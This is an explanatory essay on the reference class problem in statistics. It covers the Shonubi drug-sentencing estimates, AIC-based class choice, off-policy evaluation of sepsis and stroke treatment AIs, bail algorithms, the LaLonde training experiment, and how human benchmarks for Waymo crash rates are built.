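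For Höltgen, a set of probabilities is useful because it adds up to the number of events that occur. This test alone does not select a class. If the hospital had given all 200 patients a 67% chance of success, the forecasts would have added up to 134, the actual number of successes. Forecasts of 60% for the severe cases and 95% for the mild ones also add up to 134. But Höltgen points out that such totals help only with events that people care about equally. If success matters more in a severe case, the hospital also needs forecasts that add up among the severe cases. The 67% forecasts add up to about 107 successes there, but only 96 occurred. The choice of class therefore depends partly on what people value.

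Multicalibration extends the test to many overlapping groups at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, by Roth and Tolbert, argues that such statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

### Eight trips from Nigeria

Courts cannot leave the question open, because they must decide about one person. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Shonubi* (1993), the first of two appeal decisions in the case, customs officers in New York stopped Charles Shonubi in December 1991 as he returned from Nigeria. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. His passport and work records showed seven earlier trips, which he could not have paid for from the $12,000 a year he earned collecting tolls on the George Washington Bridge. The judges accepted that he had smuggled heroin on those trips too, but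 nobody knew how much.

Federal guidelines tied the sentence to the total weight. For someone without a record, 400 to 700 grams meant an offence level of 28 and 78 to 97 months in prison, while 3 to 10 kilograms meant level 34 and 151 to 188 months. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied the last load by eight and imposed a sentence of 151 months. The appeal court rejected this as speculation because the government had shown nothing about the size of the earlier loads.

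Weinstein then heard from statisticians, who used records of 117 other Nigerians caught at the same airport with swallowed heroin during the same period. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Shonubi* (1997) describes their estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Heroin on all eight trips | Offence level before adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Last trip only | 427 g | 28 |
| 117 smugglers, assuming that loads grow with practice | 1,479 g or 1,930 g | 32 |
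| 117 smugglers, seven loads drawn at random | 75% chance of more than 3,140 g | 34 |
| Last trip multiplied by eight | 3,419 g | 34 |

The estimates in the two middle rows differ even though both use the same 117 people. The government's expert had a computer draw seven loads at random and add them up, and repeated this 100,000 times. A panel appointed by the judge assumed that smugglers learn to carry more, so it set Shonubi's first load at the smallest amount that any of the 117 had carried and increased the loads to 427.4 grams by the last trip. One panel member put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons and considered what swallowing them would involve. Weinstein settled on 1 to 3 kilograms, added two offense levels because Shonubi had lied at his trial, and again imposed a sentence of 151 months.

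Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson objected in 2001 that Shonubi belonged to many other classes. As Buchholz reports, these included all airline passengers and all toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. Most people in both classes carry no heroin, so an estimate based on either would add almost nothing to the 427 grams. Colyvan and his colleagues thought the class should be homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not significantly change the predicted amount. This excludes the toll collectors, because dividing them by evidence of smuggling would change the prediction a great deal. It is harder to choose among Nigerian smugglers at this airport, all smugglers at this airport, and Nigerian smugglers at any airport.

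The records of the 117 smugglers also covered only trips on which officers had caught them, whereas Shonubi's seven earlier trips had gone undetected. If heavier loads are easier to detect, the records overstate what he carried on those trips. The closest reference class for them was smugglers who got through, but nobody had weighed their heroin.

The appeal court overturned the sentence a second time. It required "specific evidence" of what Shonubi himself had done, such as his drug records or his admissions, and held that data on 117 other people did not qualify. Weinstein had pointed out that the figure of 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. The court replied that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, that the estimate concerned the crime he was convicted of, and that the balloons were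 his own. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, gave a better reason. The chemist had picked the four balloons at random, so the selection was unlikely to make them differ from the rest, whereas the 117 smugglers were not a random sample from all smuggling trips.

Peter Tillers pointed out in his blog post *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) that Weinstein used these statistics to decide Shonubi's punishment, not his guilt. In Steele and Colyvan's view, cases that rest on bare statistics trouble courts because people are unsure about the model behind the evidence, which makes it unusually open to challenge, and not because the evidence lacks some special quality. The Shonubi case fits this explanation well, since a reasonable change of assumption moved the estimate by more than a kilogram.

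### Choosing between two proposals

In *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (2007), the legal scholars Allen and Pardo argued that mathematical models explain much less about the value of legal evidence than their users assume. The number a model gives for the value of a carpet fibre or DNA match depends on the reference class, and people can choose between classes only by argument and, in the end, judgement. Dale Nance replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) that reference class problems are everywhere, but that formal analysis can still help once a witness or judge has chosen a class. He denied that researchers who use such models assume there is one correct class that they can find without judgement.

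Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, tried to reduce the role of judgement in choosing a reference class. He imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will want the court to take her earlier risk from women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the company will point out that she smokes. Neither side will propose an arbitrary class that a jury's common sense would reject, such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive red sedans. Cheng argues that the court only has to decide which of the two proposed classes is better, not find the best possible one, and statisticians have methods for comparing models in this way.

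One such method is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. For each model, a statistician calculates

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. The model with the lower AIC is better. A model with more adjustable quantities always fits the existing data at least as well, partly by fitting accidents in them, and the term 2k is a charge for this. AIC is not a measure of whether a model is true. It estimates how well the model will predict new data from the same source, compared with other models fitted to the same data.

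For the 160 severe cases in which doctors followed the AI's advice, a model with a single success rate of 60% has an AIC of 217.4. Using separate rates of 70% for patients without a second illness and 30% for patients with one lowers the AIC to 199.5, so the patient should prefer the 30% figure. Splitting the 40 patients with a second illness by odd and even house numbers raises the AIC for that group from 50.9 to 52.4, so the hospital should not split them this way. The AIC results are sensible in both cases, and the method replaces Reichenbach's vague word "reliable" with a calculation.

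Other cases are closer. Suppose 18 of the 40 patients were under 75 and 8 of them did well, compared with 4 of the 22 older ones. Splitting by age lowers the AIC from 50.9 to 49.6. But the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is also common, adds ln n for each estimated quantity instead of 2, or about 3.7 with 40 patients. Splitting by age raises the BIC slightly, from 52.6 to 53.0. If the patient is 80, her doctors would quote her an 18% chance of doing well if they used the AIC and 30% if they used the BIC.

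Franklin accepts AIC as a respectable option but denies that it is the only one. He prefers to find the features relevant to the outcome, using the data and expert knowledge that lawyers can challenge in cross-examination. The right class is then the set of cases that share all those features with the case at hand, if that set is large enough. In Shonubi's case, that class is Nigerian drug smugglers at that airport during that period. Franklin thinks statistics should supplement ordinary legal argument, not replace it.

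Cheng's answer works best when both sides can use the same records. In Shonubi's case, the data on the 117 smugglers came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, a government agency. His lawyer might reasonably have proposed a class of smugglers on their early trips, but could not have tested it unless the agency had recorded how many trips each smuggler had made. AIC can compare only models of the same outcomes in the same cases, so whoever decides which cases and features go into the records also limits which classes an opponent can test. A party might leave out inconvenient cases, and AIC scores computed from the remaining cases would not reveal this. A court could partly solve the problem by ordering the party to hand over its full records, but this would not supply facts that nobody had recorded.

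### Whether neural networks avoid the trade-off

Cheng and Franklin both assume that a model with too many features will fit chance patterns in the data. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable weights, sometimes avoid this problem. Researchers have found that some very large networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, often better than smaller networks. One explanation is that the usual training method tends to produce small weights, which give irrelevant features little influence. Buchholz compares the many features in such a network to a very narrow class, the many training cases to reliable statistics, and the small influence of irrelevant features to homogeneity. If he is right, a network can sometimes meet all three requirements at once.

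Buchholz's claim is modest, and he says that many instances of the problem remain. Training may not find the best weights, and tiny changes to an image can make some networks misclassify it. His main example is image recognition, where the pixels nearly always determine what the picture shows. A patient's records, however, do not determine whether she will survive, so even an excellent network could give only a probability of survival, and two networks that are equally accurate on average could give her different probabilities. His argument also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, so whoever assembled those data has already chosen a broad reference class, which the network can only refine.

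### What a purpose can settle

Many disputes about the right class disappear once people say what they want it for. Doctors who want to predict how a patient will do may use any feature that improves their forecasts, including symptoms that don't affect the outcome. But a hospital manager comparing the AI's results with those of doctors deciding alone has to leave out severity recorded after the AI advised waiting, because the advice may have caused it. That severity would still help predict what will happen to those patients next. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can't be used to make this distinction, because including severity would improve the score whenever severity predicts the outcome.

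Blaming someone requires another reference class. An inquiry into whether a doctor was careless to follow the AI should use the cases she could have known about at the time, even if results from later patients show a lower success rate. But Baumann (2011) argues in *A Puzzle about Responsibility* that moral responsibility has its own problem of indeterminate reference classes, and proposes that the answer depends on context. The same doctor might seem careful compared with general practitioners and careless compared with specialists.

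The purpose of an estimate can also change how good the evidence must be. The Second Circuit accepted an estimate from four balloons for the crime the jury had convicted Shonubi of, but wanted stronger evidence before punishing him for seven earlier trips that prosecutors had never charged. The stricter standard was a reasonable way to protect a defendant, but it did not make any estimate of what he carried on those trips more accurate.

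Knowing what a success rate is for doesn't make up for having too little data. If the doctors of an 80-year-old patient care only about prediction, they have some reason to follow AIC and tell her 18%. But if one of the successes among the 40 patients had been in the older group instead of the younger one, AIC would have favoured keeping the ages together, and they would have told her 30%. Data from more patients would eventually show whether age matters, but not whether the hospital's published success rate should help patients predict their own results or help managers compare the AI with doctors.

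## Recommendations that were never followed

In the example of the 400 patients, doctors had followed the AI's advice half the time, so the hospital could count what happened when they did. Often nobody has followed the advice yet, because researchers have built the system from old records and want to know whether it would do better than doctors before anyone tries it on a patient. If the system recommends a high dose for a woman who received a low one, her record shows only how she did on the low dose. To judge the recommendation, the researchers have to find patients who did receive the high dose and decide that they were similar enough to her.

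Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, which means using records of someone else's decisions to estimate how a decision rule would perform. A policy here gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Researchers estimate the doctors' policy by counting how often doctors took each action in each situation.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, and an AI system would have given all of them a certain drug. Importance sampling, a common method, keeps the cases in which doctors did what the AI would have done, here by giving the drug, and gives more weight to the rarer ones.

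| | Patients | Received the drug | Survived after receiving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 100 | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild cases | 100 | 80 | 72 (90%) |

Of the 100 patients who received the drug, 82 survived. But 80 of them had mild cases, whereas the AI would have treated equal numbers of mild and severe cases. To correct for this, the researchers give each patient a weight equal to the AI's probability of doing what the doctors did, divided by the doctors' probability of doing it. A patient with a severe case who received the drug gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and one with a mild case gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. Patients who did not receive the drug get a weight of 0, because the AI would never have withheld it. With 10 severe and 72 mild survivors, the weighted number of survivors is 5 × 10 + 1.25 × 72 = 140, so the estimated survival rate under the AI is 140 out of 200, or 70%.

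When doctors make a series of decisions about each patient, the weight is a product with one ratio for every decision. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, write it as

w = ∏ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ).

Here aₜ is what the doctors did at step t, and sₜ is the patient's state, a summary of her condition at that step. The doctors' policy is π_b, and the policy under evaluation is πₑ. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is a score for how each patient did. With enough patients, this gives the right answer if the states capture everything that affected both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes, and if the doctors sometimes took each action the new policy recommends in the state where it recommends it.

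The formula treats all patients in the same state as interchangeable, so each state is a reference class. If the hospital had not recorded severity, all 200 patients would be in one state. The doctors' probability of giving the drug would be 0.5, every treated patient would get a weight of 2, and the estimate would be 2 × 82 out of 200, or 82%, compared with 70% for the same patients and the same AI when there are two states. If the researchers divide patients too finely, though, there will be states in which nobody received the recommended treatment.

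The shortage gets much worse over a long series of decisions. Suppose the AI recommends one action at each step and doctors agree with it half the time. After thirteen steps, they will have agreed with every recommendation for only one patient in 8,192. That patient gets a weight of 8,192 and the others get 0, so an estimate from 10,000 records would depend on one or two people. Researchers often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which introduces some bias but keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes. If only one patient has a nonzero weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

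### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical use of these methods is in treating sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a system that recommends doses of both every four hours, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals.

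The system had to group similar past patients. Komorowski and colleagues collected 48 measurements for each four-hour period and sorted the records with k-means, a method that divides records into a fixed number of groups and puts each one in the group whose average is nearest. This requires a similarity metric, and they first put the measurements on a common scale, which could change the verdict on the four patients in the earlier example. They chose 750 groups with the help of the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, and avoided using more than 1,000 because many would have contained very few patients. Each group was a state, and in each state the system could choose among 25 combinations of doses. It then looked for the policy with the highest expected score, where survival counted as 100 and death as −100.

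In the second set of hospitals, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI's policy and 56.9 for the doctors'. A value of 84.5 implies that roughly 8% of the patients or fewer would have died, whereas 16.4% actually did. That would be a very large gain for a disease in which, as the paper notes, efforts to find better treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the AI's recommendations, and was higher the further the doses were above or below them. They wrote that the system would need testing in clinical trials.

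### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman and colleagues had published their warning about such results a few months earlier. They studied a system similar to the AI Clinician, using records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. Three of them, including Komorowski, also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper.

Gottesman and colleagues first tested how patients were grouped. K-means starts from random points, and different starting points can produce different groups. With 100 groups, they ran the whole procedure once and then four more times on the same patients. The repeat runs recommended the same treatment as the first run only 26% of the time. With 200 groups, agreement with the first run fell to 14%. Choosing at random among 25 treatments would give about 4%. Regrouping changes which past patients a new patient is grouped with, and so which treatment appears to have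 worked best in her group. They acknowledge that 100 groups is a crude summary of sepsis, and the experiment does not show how stable the AI Clinician's 750 groups were.

Low agreement would matter less if many doses worked about equally well, and some evidence from patient records suggests that they do. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models to predict how ill sepsis patients would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later. The predictions were about as accurate without the dose data as with it, and shuffling the doses among patients made little difference. These results are preliminary, and better models might find an effect. But if the doses in the records made no measurable difference to how patients fared, an AI system cannot learn from those records which dose is best.

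Gottesman and colleagues then counted the patients their estimates depended on. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had been treated exactly as the learned policy recommended from start to finish. These patients stayed in intensive care for about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 hours for all patients, because a shorter stay gives doctors fewer chances to disagree with a policy. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The learned policy was therefore judged on a small group of sepsis patients with short stays, a reference class that nobody had deliberately chosen.

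### Why useless policies scored well

Gottesman and colleagues tested whether the estimates separated good policies from bad ones by evaluating two policies that no doctor would defend. One chose treatments at random, and the other never gave fluids or vasopressors. With one version of importance sampling, never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. The only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when they are not very ill. In theory, the weights should correct for this by counting untreated patients in severe states many times. But if doctors treated every patient in the worst states, there are no untreated patients there to count, and if a state mixes sicker and healthier patients, the untreated ones will tend to be healthier.

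The curve relating mortality to the gap between the recommended and actual doses was no better as a test. The random and no-treatment policies also produced the favourable shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero, and for vasopressors their curves were indistinguishable from the learned policy's. The reason is easiest to see for the no-treatment policy, which always recommends a dose of zero, so the gap is just the dose the patient received. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often, so mortality rises with the gap.

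The other policies produced similar curves because of how the researchers had divided up the doses. They used one level for no drug and four levels that each covered a quarter of the doses given. Most doses were small and a few were very large. Suppose the five possible recommendations were 0, 1, 3, 6 and 40 units, and a very sick patient received 100. The gap between the recommended dose and the dose given would be 94 to 100 units for four of the five recommendations, so it would depend very little on which of those four the policy made. Except where a policy recommended the highest level, its curve nearly matched the curve for no treatment.

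Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised similar objections to the published system in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Komorowski and colleagues had built 500 versions of their model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues also pointed out that when a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but the patient gets almost no weight in the AI's score if the AI would have done something different. An AI that disagrees with the doctors about hard cases is therefore barely judged on them.

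Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because its evaluation used only the healthiest patients, but denied that this explained the AI's score, since the AI recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the AI's preferred treatment more than 5% of the time. They objected that Jeter's attempt to reproduce the system used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They also wrote that the AI Clinician was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

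The reply shows that the AI did not score well simply by avoiding drugs, but not that the patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations were a fair sample. A treatment that doctors choose 5% of the time is common enough to study as a single decision, but if each decision were independent, only one patient in 8,000 would receive it three times in a row. If an evaluation method ranks withholding treatment above the doctors' decisions, it is also weak evidence for any other policy it ranks above them.

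Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) later found the same instability on a larger scale. In *Position*, they ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records and found that the performance of such systems varied considerably with the evaluation method and how the researchers had set up the problem. Random policies sometimes did better. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded that old records are better suited to refining existing practice than to discovering new treatments, because more patients have had treatment that matches a policy close to what doctors already do.

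### When the outcome measure carries the bias

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found a different way for an AI to look better than it is. Rhee trained systems to choose among six drug strategies for preventing further clots in stroke patients, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry covering 20 hospitals. Reweighting was unworkable because the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 94 patients. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the score that a policy would achieve.

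The score was based mainly on how disabled patients were three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). With an added penalty for patients who deteriorated soon after arrival, the AI's policy scored 0.0101 higher than the doctors'. One point on the disability scale is worth about 0.167, so the gain was roughly 0.06 points per patient. This is small, but a gap this large would rarely arise by chance if there were no real difference (p = 0.0002).

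Rhee then trained another model to forecast each patient's disability from information available before treatment. These forecasts accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee subtracted the forecast from the actual result, so a patient scored well only by doing better than forecast, and made the same correction to the penalty for early deterioration. The AI's advantage fell to 0.0025, with a p-value of 0.291. When Rhee used disability after one year as the outcome for 35,744 of the patients, the correction turned an advantage of 0.0133 into a deficit of 0.0004.

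This failure resembles a badly chosen reference class because a difference between patients looks like an effect of treatment. Patients with severe strokes receive different drugs from those with mild strokes and also recover less well. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome compares each patient with others who had the same prospects on arrival, as a good reference class would.

Here, however, the bias came through the outcome measure, which reflected how ill patients had been at the start as well as how much treatment had helped them. Rhee's states contained 421 features, including severity on admission, and both policies were evaluated on the same patients. Rhee also calculated an E-value, a standard check of how strong unrecorded confounding would have to be to explain a result away. The value of 18.37 would normally be reassuring, but an E-value does not test for bias in the outcome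 measure.

It is less clear why the correction had such a large effect. A forecast made before treatment is the same whichever drug the patient receives. Subtracting it changes both policies' average scores by the same amount, so a perfect evaluation would find the same difference between them with or without the correction. The fall therefore suggests that the evaluation model had counted part of the effect of severity as an effect of treatment. Other changes may have contributed. The corrected score omitted an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and Rhee appears to have retrained the AI for each version of the score, in which case the two figures are for different policies.

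The correction could also have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it might remove up to 27% of a true effect, which is too little to explain the whole fall. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected figure runs from about −0.002 to 0.007, so a small advantage remains possible. These hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, and an AI might help more where care varies more.

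### Defendants who stayed in jail

In a bail decision, a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, mainly by considering whether the person would miss court or commit a crime if released. The records show what happened when the judge released someone an algorithm would have jailed, but not what would have happened if the judge had released someone the algorithm would have released, because people in jail have no opportunity to miss court.

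Judges see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing or whether relatives come to support him. If judges use this information well, the defendants they jail are riskier than released defendants with similar records. Researchers who assume that the two groups would have behaved alike would then give the algorithm credit for releases that would have gone badly.

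Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem with records from New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while cases are assigned to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants on average, even in characteristics that nobody recorded.

An invented example shows how this helps. Suppose lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 144 miss court, and the strict judges release 800, of whom 120 miss court. The algorithm picks the 100 people it rates riskiest among the 900 the lenient judges released. If 40 of those 100 missed court, jailing them would leave 800 people released and 104 missed appearances, compared with 120 for the strict judges. The algorithm did better than the strict judges at choosing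 whom else to jail, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

Comparing judges can test an algorithm that jails more people than lenient judges do, but not one that releases people whom even lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimates are that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. To produce these estimates, they had to predict what jailed defendants would have done if released, using the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. The estimates therefore assume that the two groups would have behaved similarly, an assumption that the comparison between judges avoids. They also depend on the outcome chosen. A judge may care more about preventing violence than about missed appearances, and the researchers ran separate checks for this.

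### Testing comparison groups against an experiment

All these methods estimate what would have happened under a different decision, and usually nobody can check the estimate. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found a way to check. As Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, the American programme National Supported Work had offered up to a year of training and work experience to people with very poor job prospects. The organisers assigned places at random. Among the men in LaLonde's sample, the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

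LaLonde then set aside the men who had been randomly refused a place and replaced them with men from two national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment might have done. He adjusted for differences such as age, education and earlier earnings, using the standard statistical methods of the time. The new estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, which implied that training had lowered the men's earnings. The survey groups were a poor match for the men in the programme, who had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975. The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000, depending on the survey, and were around nine or ten years older. LaLonde tried narrower groups, for example by leaving out men who had a job in March 1976, but still could not reliably reproduce the experimental result.

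In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results from part of the same data. They used the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given features receives the treatment. This score measures similarity by giving weight to the features that distinguish participants from non-participants, and it let them discard survey members who resembled nobody in the programme. Their estimates came close to the experimental figure, and they concluded that the methods worked if researchers compared participants with similar non-participants.

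Imbens and Xu's reassessment supports only part of that conclusion. They found that a range of modern methods give similar estimates once the two groups overlap, meaning that every participant has comparable non-participants. But the methods all adjust for the same recorded features, so they can agree and still be wrong. To check for this, Imbens and Xu ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. Training that starts after 1975 cannot change 1975 earnings, so if a comparison of participants with apparently similar survey members shows an "effect" on those earnings, the groups must differ in some way that the adjustment missed. The LaLonde data generally failed these tests, so a researcher without the experiment would have had good reason to distrust even an estimate that was close to the truth.

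Evaluations of medical AI could benefit from the same kind of check. If patients whose doctors agreed with the AI were already recovering faster before the agreement, the agreement cannot fully explain why they did better afterward.

### What randomization settles

Randomization removes the need to find similar cases for the comparison group, whether with a similarity metric, a propensity score or a model of how doctors choose treatments. If a hospital decides by coin toss whether doctors will follow the AI, the two groups of patients will be alike on average, even in features that nobody recorded. Any difference in results beyond what chance would produce is then an effect of the decision.

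A randomized comparison works only if the researchers keep track of the people they randomized. The evaluation of National Supported Work covered about 6,600 people, but LaLonde's sample of men had only 722, partly because many participants never completed the later interviews. If training had made people with poor results more likely to drop out, those who remained in the two groups would no longer have been comparable.

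Random assignment also doesn't determine who enters the experiment, and this can change the answer considerably. Dehejia and Wahba needed the men's 1974 earnings, so they kept only those for whom that information was available, including 62% of the trained men. In this smaller sample the estimated benefit was $1,794, more than twice LaLonde's $886. Both figures come from comparing men who got a place at random with men who did not. But 60% of the trained men in the smaller sample had been unemployed in 1975, compared with 37% in LaLonde's, and Imbens and Xu suggest that such differences may explain the gap. The original evaluation also found a large benefit for women and almost none for young people who had left school early. Someone considering a similar programme would still have to decide which of these groups she belongs to.

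A trial of a medical AI would have the same limitation. In the example of the 400 patients, the AI's advantage was ten percentage points among severe cases and five among mild ones. If severity were the only confounder, a perfectly run trial would be expected to show an advantage of nine points with 80% severe cases and six points with 80% mild cases. Researchers could report results separately for severe and mild cases, but each group would be smaller, and they could divide the patients in many other ways until some group showed the result they wanted. This is one reason to register the analysis in advance.

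If a hospital randomly chooses half of its doctors to see an AI's recommendations, the trial measures the effect of offering the advice rather than the effect of following it, because doctors can ignore what they see. If they ignore it mostly in severe cases, the trial will show little about whether the AI was right about those patients, and the evidence would have to come from the few severe cases in which doctors followed the advice.

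## Which human drivers a driverless car is compared with

No city randomly assigns passengers to driverless cars or human drivers, so researchers compare the cars with a human benchmark. This benchmark is the rate of an outcome among human drivers, such as injury crashes per million miles, and researchers compare it with the same rate for the cars. Someone has to decide which drivers, roads, vehicles and crashes to include in the benchmark.

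Much of the evidence concerns Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo calculates that in 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The cars had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. The comparison excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them.

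### How a human benchmark is built

Human crash rates vary widely between cities, so Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates. Its benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one.

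Crash rates also vary within a city and tend to be higher in dense districts, so Waymo weights each small area by the miles its cars drive there. Distance is a poor guide to which areas are alike. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that downtown Phoenix resembles downtown Austin in its street grid, traffic signals and pedestrians more than it resembles suburban Phoenix. Jang trained a similarity metric on features like these, but calculated that its advantage would be detectable only with data from about twelve cities.

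Matching by location still leaves differences between trips. People crash more often late at night, but the traffic estimates are annual averages, so Waymo cannot use them to match trips by time of day. Gaps like this give some support to David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who thinks it is still unknown whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people do on comparable trips (Fortune, 2026).

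Waymo also restricts the benchmark to passenger vehicles and to the types of road its cars use. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) used a study that recorded about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars. These drivers crashed about twice as often per mile on other roads as on freeways, where they drove 28% of their miles. If injury crashes in Waymo's cities follow the same pattern, adding freeways would lower the benchmark by about 14% and make Waymo look worse. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, have published separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets for future comparisons that include freeway driving.

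The comparison also depends on how serious a crash must be to count. Companies that run driverless cars have had to report very minor contacts to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while most records of human crashes come from the police, who seldom hear about a scraped bumper. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Counting only deaths would exclude minor contacts, but deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) cites a national rate of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles in 2018. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's total mileage. Waymo instead compares injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag.

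NHTSA estimates that police also miss about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate, in effect dividing the reported rate by 0.68. NHTSA's estimate is national and may not fit every city.

Finally, the benchmark has to count crashes the way the company's records do. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A company's records resemble the second figure, because they count the company's own cars and miles. Nationally, there are about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A company whose cars crashed 2.5 times per million miles would look 32% worse than human drivers if compared with the crash rate and 24% better if compared with the crashed-vehicle rate.

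The following table compares Waymo's rate of 0.67 with other benchmarks. The figures are rough because the adjustments for freeways and for vehicles per crash use national data that are not specific to injury crashes.

| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| With freeways included | 3.24 | 79% lower |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% lower |
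| Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.09 | 68% lower |
| Phoenix drivers only | 1.95 | 66% lower |
| All four changes together | 0.63 | 6% higher |

None of these changes would make the comparison fairer, but each would be an easy mistake to make. Waymo's advantage disappears only when someone makes all four.

### Which crashes a person would have reported

Waymo calculated its own advantage, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research organisation funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study, published in July, of crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first removed duplicate reports, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash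 had happened.

That left 736 crashes. The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, based on the type of impact, the damage and any injuries. They counted all crashes in which an airbag deployed, but not crashes in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 met this standard. These included 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles, 64 of which happened with no human driver.

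Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period and had about 1.3 reportable crashes per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, who drove about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was also 81% lower for injury crashes and 85% lower for crashes involving a single vehicle.

The 68% figure depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were reportable. If they judged 22% of Waymo's own crashes reportable, as in the full set, then counting all of them would have multiplied its rate by about 4.6 and put it nearly 50% above the human rate. That comparison would have been unfair to Waymo, since human drivers do not report most of their minor scrapes.

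Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), checked that judgement by giving a language model a written definition of a reportable crash. The model classified 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose by the same percentage, its advantage would fall from 68% to about 60%.

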